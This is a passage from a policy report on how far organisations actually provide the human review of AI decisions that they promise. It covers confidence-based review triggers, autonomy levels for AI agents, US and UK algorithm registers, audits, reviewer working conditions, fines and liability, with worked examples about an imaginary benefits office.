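An organisation that promises human review of "low-confidence" outputs could keep its promise and review almost nothing, because the share of outputs selected can depend heavily on how the model is configured. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy: what AI assurance needs to establish in public services*, used eight configurations of the same OpenAI model to sort 1,200 questions to UK prime ministers by topic. Accuracy ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%, but a rule that sent outputs scoring below 0.99 to a person would have selected 0.9% of them under one configuration and 41.0% under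 another. Part of that difference may come from how the software extracted the scores, since in some configurations it could take them from text before the final answer. Yorke also raised one configuration's reported accuracy from 69.6% to 79.0% by leaving out questions on which the configurations disagreed.

### Weighting by severity and reversibility

One compromise between 0.9% and 90% is to give high-stakes decisions more weight. Weighted coverage is the total weight of the reviewed decisions divided by the total weight of all decisions. Whoever sets the weights can get almost any figure between those two. If each high-stakes decision in the firm counts as much as ten routine ones, weighted coverage is about 8%. It is 45% if each counts as much as 100, and 82% if each counts as much as 1,000.

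Existing risk scores can't be used to weight actions by how serious they are. Anthropic had Claude rate the risk of agents' actions from 1 to 10, and requests to retrieve and display patients' medical records averaged 4.4 while autonomous cryptocurrency trades averaged 2.2. Anthropic uses the ratings to compare actions and doesn't treat them as precise measurements. Using them as weights would count displaying a medical record as twice as serious as a trade, which the ratings can't establish.

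Reversibility is also hard to judge. The benefits office can pay the cleaner the money it wrongly withheld, but it can't undo an eviction that followed. Even a mistake that could be reversed stays in place until someone notices it. Evaluators could therefore count a decision as reversible only if the person affected would normally find out about a mistake and could get it corrected before it caused lasting harm.

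The organisation under review shouldn't set the weights, because it could give the highest ones to the decisions it already reviews. A regulator is a better choice, provided that it fixes the weights before it sees any coverage figures and consults people subject to the decisions. A benefits claimant, for example, knows better than a software supplier how much harm a two-month delay does. The regulator should also publish unweighted coverage for each level of severity and reversibility, so that anyone who disagrees with its weights can apply their own.

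### Could a grade for the AI agent replace the logs?

Logs are hard to obtain, so it would be convenient to grade an AI agent once and assume that everyone who uses it works at that grade. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, distinguishes scales based on how well the agent performs tasks, on the agent's role, and on the user's role. The last kind is closest to human oversight. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, propose five levels:

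| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice and preferences while the agent leads |
| 4 | Approver | Responds only when the agent is stuck or needs consent for a consequential action |
| 5 | Observer | Can read the logs and switch the agent off |

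The word "approver" can mislead, because a level 4 agent takes most actions without approval. An agent that needs approval for every action is closer to level 1. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the same levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones.

Feng and colleagues grade what an agent is *designed* to do without its user. They suggest that an independent body could issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. But a company could run an agent certified for level 4 at level 2, so a certificate would not show how much autonomy the agent typically has in use.

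Feng and colleagues propose assigning an agent's level with tests that begin without a user and add more help in each round until the agent succeeds often enough. An agent that passes alone gets level 5. However, an agent could fail alone because it waits for permission or because it is bad at the task. Feng and colleagues want to keep these two things apart, but you couldn't tell from the level which one was the cause.

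Code inspection takes less effort because nobody has to run the agent. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) had three researchers rate ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source toolkit for agents. They rated seven as never consulting the user, one as consulting the user about when to stop, and two as always consulting the user. However, one of the seven had a component that needed a person's input. Under AutoGen's "always" setting, an agent can also continue after a delay if its developer has set up an automatic reply. Cihon and colleagues acknowledge that code alone doesn't capture how agents interact with users in real time.

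*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) recorded 45 items of information about each of 30 prominent commercial agents, including its autonomy level and which actions need approval. It relied on public information and correspondence with developers, and didn't test how the agents behaved. It found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries on safety, and only four agents had safety evaluations of the agent itself rather than just its underlying model. Four agents that act autonomously had no documented way to stop them. The first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), had also found little information about safety, though plenty about capabilities.

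Most products in the Index span several levels. Staufer and colleagues place Claude Code at levels 1 to 4 and ChatGPT Agent at 2 to 4, depending on how people use them. HubSpot's business agents require approval by default, but customers can let automatically triggered ones run without it. Whether an agent reaches the top level also depends on the definition. Staufer and colleagues put some deployed agents at level 5, while *Defining AI Agents* repeats a claim that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation.

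None of these methods can provide the evidence of practice that a comparison needs. Suppose 1,000 firms use an agent that can run at levels 1 to 4. If 900 run it at level 2 and 100 at level 4, those 100 could account for most of its decisions, and no grade for the product would show this. The levels would be more useful as labels for individual decisions in a log. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) takes a similar approach by letting one AI system have different levels in different tasks. The Index is good evidence of what developers tell customers about approval, which belongs with the stated principles.

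### A design that could run every year

A repeated measure could combine parts of these methods. The design described here is a synthesis and nobody has tested it as a whole.

A measure of the gap between principle and practice would start with a few fixed kinds of decision, such as loan refusals, rejected job applications, benefit cuts and account suspensions. It would define each by its effect on a person, so that an organisation couldn't exclude its decisions by calling its AI's output a recommendation. The survey questions would keep the same wording every year. If a question had to change, pollsters would test the old and new versions on random halves of one sample.

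Two readers would separately code each organisation's public promises. They would record which decisions a promise covers, whether review comes before the decision takes effect, and whether the reviewer can change the result. Like Staufer and colleagues, they would record "none found" separately from a confirmed "none". A second reader is needed because one reader can miss a lot, as New York City's officials did when they checked employers under the hiring law.

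Researchers should publish how closely their readers agree. Cihon and colleagues used a statistic that is 0 when raters agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.65 for human involvement but only 0.30 for the actions an agent could take, which is too low to support a yearly trend. For the Index, a second annotator reviewed all 1,350 entries, and 37 had discrepancies. That is reassuring, but a reader who checks someone else's answer may agree more readily than one who starts from the original document.

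To measure practice, an independent inspector would draw random samples from each organisation's logs. If she drew 1,000 decisions at random from the firm with a million, only about ten would be high-stakes, so she would sample each group separately. By sampling 400 of the 10,000 high-stakes decisions, she could estimate the 90% coverage to within about three percentage points.

She should also check 400 of the decisions that the firm calls routine. If eight of them are high-stakes, the firm has probably mislabelled about 19,800 high-stakes decisions as routine, nearly twice the number it reports as high-stakes. Coverage of high-stakes decisions would then be about 30% instead of 90%. Because the estimate rests on eight cases, the true figure could be from about 19% to 45%, and she would need a larger sample before making a precise claim against the firm.

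Repeating the measurement every year would show a trend only if the measure stayed the same. This is difficult to achieve. Staufer and colleagues kept just nine of the Index's 45 items unchanged from the previous edition, with good reason, because the products had changed a lot. A yearly measure could keep a small core of items fixed and let the rest change. It should also follow some of the same organisations each year and add a new random sample, so that new companies and those that stop using AI don't distort the trend unnoticed.

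The results for each kind of decision would appear together but not as a single score. For loan refusals, they might look like this, with invented figures:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Adults who want a person to review every refusal | 70% of adults |
| Lenders that promise this | 24 of 60 lenders |
| Refusals that those 24 lenders review in time | 85% of their refusals |
| Refusals that all 60 lenders review in time | 40% of all refusals |

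If the ten lenders with the worst records withdrew their promises the next year and no lender changed how it reviews loans, the third row might rise to 95%. On its own, that would look like progress, but the second row would fall to 14 lenders and the fourth would stay at 40%.

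## Governance tools that could narrow the gap

If a lender reviews only 40% of its refusals, publishing that figure won't necessarily make it review more. Governments and employers have other tools, but most improve only one or two of the four steps between a rule and a corrected decision.

### Proof before deployment

Most oversight rules let an agency use an algorithm as long as a person reviews its output. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green proposes that agencies assume human oversight doesn't work until they have evidence that it does. Under his remedy, which he calls institutional oversight, the agency first writes a report that justifies both the algorithm and the planned human oversight. The public, or a body accountable to it, must then approve the report before the agency may use the algorithm. This mainly improves the third step,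 because the agency has to find out whether its reviewers recognise errors.

Green first considers whether an algorithm should be used for the decision at all. He would ban some uses, such as facial recognition and predictive policing, however accurate they are. For the rest, he considers how much the decision needs individual discretion and how trustworthy the algorithm is. He considers an algorithm trustworthy if it is open to inspection and has passed rigorous tests for the task, with stricter standards for higher-stakes decisions.

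| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | People decide, with help from the algorithm only where research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm decides, mostly or entirely | People decide, with help from the algorithm only where research shows a benefit |

In the imaginary benefits office, adding up a claimant's wages needs little discretion and deciding on a hardship payment needs a lot. Green's scheme could therefore let software that passed its tests calculate the cleaner's income almost alone. He warns that too much human involvement in such a decision could make it worse.

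If people and the algorithm will work together, the agency must show that the combination improves on people alone. Green suggests quick experiments with members of the public, followed by laboratory experiments with the officials who would use the system. After launch, the agency would keep monitoring its reviewers, for example by checking their overrides for racial disparities.

Green found no policy that required testing people and the algorithm together before deployment. Parts of his second stage already exist. Since 2018, city departments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, have had to publish a report on any surveillance technology they want to use, discuss it at an open meeting and get the city council's approval. US federal agencies publish draft regulations, take comments and explain how the final version responds to them, and Green would extend this procedure to algorithms.

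The scheme could fail because officials may be more careful in a laboratory than in a busy office, an agency may design an easy test, and few people will comment on a program that matches wage records. It also favors human decisions by making them the default without requiring anyone to test them. An agency whose staff get 12% of claims wrong could keep having them decide claims for years while it collects evidence about a system that gets 5% wrong. Testing the staff and the system in the same study would fix this. Testing would not address Green's other concern, that effective oversight can make an unjust system harder to oppose.

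### Public registers

Outsiders can use a register to see which systems an agency uses and which safeguards it claims to have. This helps with the first step, scope, because people can't ask whether a rule covers a system they have never heard of.

The US federal government's register depends on how agencies classify their own systems. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. It requires most agencies to publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses and to mark the "high-impact" ones, where the AI's output is a "principal basis" for a decision that significantly affects rights or safety. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to test these uses, assess their impact, monitor them, train staff, arrange suitable human oversight and, where appropriate, offer a timely human review and appeal. They had to stop any use that didn't comply. An agency's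 chief AI officer can waive a requirement, but Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* notes that the agency must disclose the waiver.

Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts more than 3,600 AI uses at 41 agencies in the 2025 inventories, 69% more than the year before. Agencies marked 445 of them as high-impact. They left out some required information about safeguards for more than 85% of the high-impact uses already deployed. The public can't tell from a blank entry whether the safeguard is missing or just unreported.

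Agencies filed those inventories before the April deadline. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes how 28 agencies handled the deadline. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the entries for its 90 deployed high-impact uses and withdrew four others from deployment. NASA said its only high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed unfinished monitoring plans and no completed independent review. At least five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had neither posted an update nor replied.

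A yearly inventory can also go out of date quickly. According to FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026), the FBI listed 50 AI uses in January, and its chief AI officer said in August that it had approved 139. The bureau had completed none of the requirements for the nine deployed high-impact uses it disclosed in January. It says the new uses will appear in its next inventory.

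Hardly any agency has used a waiver. An agency can publish a waiver to avoid one requirement, but it can avoid all of them by deciding that the use isn't high-impact. Brookings found 32 uses that agencies had marked as risky in 2024 but not in 2025, nine of them in law enforcement at the Justice Department. In more than half of these cases, the agency's reason was that the AI wasn't the "principal basis" for a decision. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* counts 110 uses that agencies decided weren't high-impact even though they fell into a presumed high-impact category.

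Some of those decisions may be right, but the public can't judge them without knowing the reasons. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* reports that the department downgraded an identity-checking tool for travellers without explanation and deleted the risk information it had published. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's AI policy, told FedScoop that a test of whether AI is part of the decision-making process would be much easier to apply. Her test would cover many more uses, so the government would probably need lighter duties for the minor ones.

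Human review can remove a use from the high-impact class. MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring* describes guidance that the government's personnel office issued in August 2026 on AI in federal hiring. The office generally doesn't treat the AI as a principal basis for a decision if an official examines the applicant's record independently and decides on that basis, but it does if the official only ratifies the AI's output. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal* (2026) reports that the office expects AI that supports evaluating applicants to fall outside the class.

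The distinction between examining and ratifying is the right one, but an agency cannot tell which its officials are doing without evidence of how they behave. Uses outside the class are not subject to the monitoring that could provide this evidence. Agencies must still keep their hiring actions auditable, so an outside auditor could check.

The UK has a similar register, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which the government introduced in 2021 and made compulsory for central departments in 2024. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee complained in March 2025 that the register had held only 33 records that January. To calculate a completeness rate, someone would have to count the tools that departments should have recorded.

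Even a complete record can leave out a lot. Yorke's *Beyond Accuracy* notes that departments may leave the model specification blank for some off-the-shelf products, and that they name an accountable role rather than a person. A record describes any arrangements for review, but a claimant can't learn from it how often reviewers catch mistakes.

### Logs and outside audits

Logs and audits can expose weaknesses at every step, but someone has to act on the results. In its 2025 paper, the EDPS recommends regular external audits of both the reviewers' work and the software. Auditors would examine how much reviewers rely on the system, whether they should record their own judgment first, whether they have enough time and information, and whether their employer encourages them to disagree.

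Outside reviewers can also question decisions that don't appear in an agency's own logs. The US Small Business Administration identified no high-impact AI uses in its inventory. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that the agency's inspector general has since told it to classify such uses better. In New York City, state auditors found at least 17 potential violations of the hiring law at companies where the city had found one.

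Auditors can't examine AI use that nobody recorded. *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (Will, 2026) reports National Archives guidance that federal record-keeping rules don't apply to AI used for "personal convenience". This is reasonable for an official who has a chatbot tidy up his notes. But suppose he asks it which of two applicants looks better and writes up the decision in his own words. If his agency classes that as personal convenience, the file won't show that AI was involved.

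When there are too many decisions to check them all, auditors can check a sample. The EDPS points out that sampling usually finds mistakes after they have taken effect, and that it doesn't help people whose cases aren't in the sample. It recommends samples that represent different groups of people, with more checks on risky or uncertain cases. It also cites legal scholar Johann Laux's proposal to rotate auditors or limit their terms so that they don't grow too close to the organisation they audit.

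### Working conditions for reviewers

Employers control most of what determines whether reviewers catch and correct errors. The EDPS recommends stable contracts, fair pay, enough time for each case, clear authority to override the system, and no open or hidden penalty for doing so. In some Polish job centres, by contrast, local managers discouraged counsellors from changing the system's profiles or even forbade it, because the managers feared scrutiny from above.

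The EDPS also recommends training on cases in which the system failed, and cites research in which direct exposure to failures reduced automation bias. Airlines have a longer record, and The Straits Times notes that they have learned to train pilots in how automation can fail and to have them fly by hand occasionally. The evidence for caseload limits is less direct. Reviewers clearly can't check a file properly in seconds, but experiments show that people also accept wrong answers when they aren't in a hurry.

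A caseload limit requires an office to hire more staff or review fewer cases. The benefits office would need 10,000 staff hours instead of 7,500 to spend 7.5 minutes on each of its 80,000 reviews, so it would have to hire one or two more caseworkers to keep reviewing the same number of claims.

The EDPS also suggests having two people check each important decision. They can work in sequence, so that the second sees what the first decided, or separately. Separate reviews protect the second person's independence but can still miss many errors. Suppose each of the office's caseworkers catches 30% of errors and wrongly rejects 1% of correct proposals, and their mistakes are unrelated. If an objection from either one changes the decision, together they catch 51% of the errors in the cases they review and wrongly reject about 2% of the correct proposals.

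The office would then correct about 1,840 errors a year instead of 1,080, but it would create about 1,510 new ones instead of 760. Total errors would fall by about 320, the same as with one reviewer, for twice the work. Two reviewers are worth paying for when a missed error does much more harm than a false override, or when a third person settles their disagreements.

### Approval only at critical points

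An organisation can also save its reviewers' attention for the decisions that matter most. Singapore's governance framework for AI agents, published in January 2026, takes this approach. According to Digi.no, a Norwegian technology site, people approve an agent's actions only at critical and irreversible points, technical limits confine the agent to a defined task, and "watchdog" agents monitor its behaviour and raise an alarm if it deviates. Limiting human approval to these points deliberately reduces coverage in the hope of a higher catch rate.

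The evidence is indirect. Users of Anthropic's coding agent reject its plans for whole tasks far more often than they reject its individual commands, but that doesn't show they would catch more mistakes by reviewing plans.

The approach depends on recognising critical points in advance. Suppose the benefits office requires approval for any cut above €100 a month. An agent with a faulty wage calculation could then cut 10,000 awards by €90 each and take €900,000 a month from claimants without anyone's approval. The office would also need a limit on the total, such as a rule that stops the agent after 50 cuts in a day.

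An AI's confidence score is a convenient trigger for human review, but it can be a bad one. In one configuration that Yorke tested, a rule that sends uncertain outputs to a person would have selected the least confident 36%. The other outputs were right 83.6% of the time, compared with 69.6% for all outputs, so the rule would have picked out many of the errors. In another configuration, the same rule would have selected only 0.9% of outputs, and the rest were right 68.7% of the time, almost the same as the overall 68.5%.

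Watchdog agents may share the weaknesses of the agents they monitor. All eight of Yorke's configurations used the same model, and on 191 of 1,199 questions they all chose the same topic while the human coders chose a different one. The human coders may sometimes have been wrong, but agreement between copies of one model is weak evidence that the model is right. A watchdog built on a different model, or a simple fixed rule, would probably be more independent.

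### Appeals to a person

An appeal gives an organisation a second chance to review and correct a decision, but usually after the decision has taken effect. To appeal, people also have to know about the decision, suspect a mistake and have the energy to complain.

Suppose half of the benefits office's 5,000 yearly errors favour the claimant, who is unlikely to object. Cigna expected 5% of its automated refusals to be appealed. If the same share of the other 2,500 claimants appeal and the office corrects 80% of those cases, it will fix 100 errors. If the letter shows how the office calculated the claimant's income and gives a phone number, perhaps 30% will appeal, and the office will fix 600. The EDPS wants explanations clear enough for people to understand and challenge a decision.

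An appeal works better if the office delays a cut until someone has decided the appeal, because the cleaner would keep her money in the meantime. But the office would sometimes have to recover overpayments, and some people would appeal only to gain time. The person who hears the appeal should also start from the documents, because a second reviewer who sees only the system's total may make the same mistake as the first.

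Organisations also have to build the appeals process. In the April inventory that FedScoop examined, the US State Department gave no information about an appeals process for either of its two remaining high-impact uses. If the office corrects the cleaner's award but doesn't tell the engineers about the duplicated wage entries, the next claimant will have to appeal too.

### Fines

Fines give organisations a reason to improve the way they correct decisions, although a fine doesn't correct a decision itself. Under the GDPR, a company that breaks the rules on solely automated decisions can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher.

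Actual fines are usually much smaller. Berlin's data protection authority fined a bank €300,000 in 2023 because it wouldn't explain why its software had refused a credit card to a customer with a good credit record. In 2025 Hamburg's authority fined a financial company €492,000 for similar failures. Italy's authority fined the food delivery company Foodinho €5 million in 2024 over its handling of more than 35,000 riders' data. Among other breaches, the company hadn't given riders a proper way to obtain human intervention in automated decisions or to contest them.

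These cases mostly concern missing explanations or procedures. An authority can prove these failures from a company's letters and systems, but it would need a test or a large sample of cases to prove that reviewers miss most errors. Fines may therefore encourage companies to write better letters and appoint reviewers without improving the reviews. A small risk of a fine is also easy to ignore. If one offender in 50 pays €300,000, the average cost per offender is €6,000, much less than a caseworker's salary.

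Fines are less effective against public bodies, because taxpayers pay them. Yorke notes that the EU's AI Act lets each member state decide how far to fine its own public authorities. A court order to stop using a system, or to reopen old cases, would often do more for the people the system harmed.

### Who takes the blame

Legal liability can encourage careful oversight only if it falls on someone who can improve the system. Often it falls on someone who can't, a situation for which the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone." In a 2019 passage quoted in The Straits Times, she describes a person in an automated system who "bears the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities" when the system fails.

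A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 shows how hard it can be to divide the blame. A self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian while its safety driver watched a television show on her phone. The EDPS reports that US investigators blamed her distraction but also found that Uber's system did too little to make sure she was paying attention. Prosecutors brought no criminal charges against Uber, while the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She bore some of the blame, but people predictably lose concentration when they watch a car drive itself for hours, and only Uber could have designed the job differently.

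After a failure, the EDPS wants organisations to look for causes in the design, procedures and workload before they blame the operator. Green's written justification would help by recording which leaders decided to adopt the system and what evidence they had. The law could also presume that the organisation is responsible for a missed error unless it shows that the reviewer had enough time, information and authority. The benefits office couldn't show this in the cleaner's case, because its caseworker couldn't edit the income figure.

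Reviewers would still have to answer for deliberate neglect or discrimination. An organisation that is liable for every error its reviewers miss may tell them to reject anything doubtful, so it should also be liable for harmful false overrides.

### Cost, delay and the reviewer who makes things worse

Nearly all of these tools need staff. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, reports an IT official at the US Agriculture Department saying that cuts make human oversight untenable. The problem is real, but an office should count the staff time for review when it decides whether to buy a system. Suppose the benefits office's AI saves ten minutes of work on each of 100,000 claims, or about 16,700 hours a year. A proper review of 80,000 claims takes 10,000 hours, so the office still saves 6,700. If the AI saves only five minutes a claim, proper review takes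 more time than the AI saves, and the office can save money only by reviewing badly or not at all.

Delay matters most when the person affected is waiting for something, such as a payment. The office could let the system pay claims in full immediately and require a caseworker to review only cuts, refusals and fraud holds. This would miss some overpayments, but nobody would have to wait for a review that couldn't improve their result.

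A reviewer can also make a more accurate system's decisions worse. Experiments found that when the AI was better than the person, the two together did worse on average than the AI alone. One answer is to have a second caseworker check only the overrides. The benefits office has 1,960 overrides a year, so checking them at 15 minutes each would take 490 hours. If the second caseworker reversed 80% of the 760 harmful overrides and mistakenly reversed 10% of the 1,080 that corrected an error, total errors would fall from 4,680 to 4,180. The first caseworkers might then override the AI less often, because only their overrides would be checked. The office could reduce this effect by also checking a random sample of cases where they agreed with the AI.

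### Not automating, and automating openly

An organisation can also choose not to use AI for a decision. Digi.no suggests that this is sometimes the most responsible choice, and several US cities and states have banned or suspended police use of facial recognition or predictive policing. Avoiding AI suits decisions that need a lot of discretion, and those for which an organisation can't provide the oversight it would have to promise.

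People make mistakes too. In 2020 the UK's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades after the pandemic stopped exams. The EDPS reports that about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and that Ofqual's external advisers had no power to change the algorithm. Within days, the government replaced the algorithm's grades with the teachers' predictions. These were flawed too, since the share of A-levels with one of the top two grades was then about 50% higher than the year before.

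A ban may also push AI use out of sight. If the benefits office forbids its caseworkers to use AI but doubles their workload, some of them may consult a chatbot on their phones, which leaves no log to check.

An organisation can instead admit that nobody reviews certain decisions and protect people in other ways. The UK now generally allows this, with safeguards such as human intervention on request. The organisation could also publish error rates, test for unfairness between groups, check automatically for known faults such as duplicated wages, and compensate people for mistakes.

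Reviewing fewer claims more carefully can make better use of the same staff. Suppose the benefits office openly automates 90,000 claims and spends its 7,500 hours on the 10,000 in which an error is most likely or most harmful. Each review can now take 45 minutes. If those claims contain 1,500 of the 5,000 errors, caseworkers catch 80% of them, and 90% of the caught errors lead to the right decision, as before, the office will correct 1,080 errors. That is as many as it corrected when it reviewed 80,000 claims. With the same 1% rate of false overrides, it will create 85 new errors instead of 760. The gain depends on choosing the right claims, and the office would have to keep auditing the other 90,000 to know whether it had.

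Some people would still object to the unreviewed decisions because they want a person to decide their case, even when the AI is more accurate. Openness wouldn't satisfy them, but it would let them argue about the actual arrangement, since the benefits office could no longer tell them that a human was in the loop.
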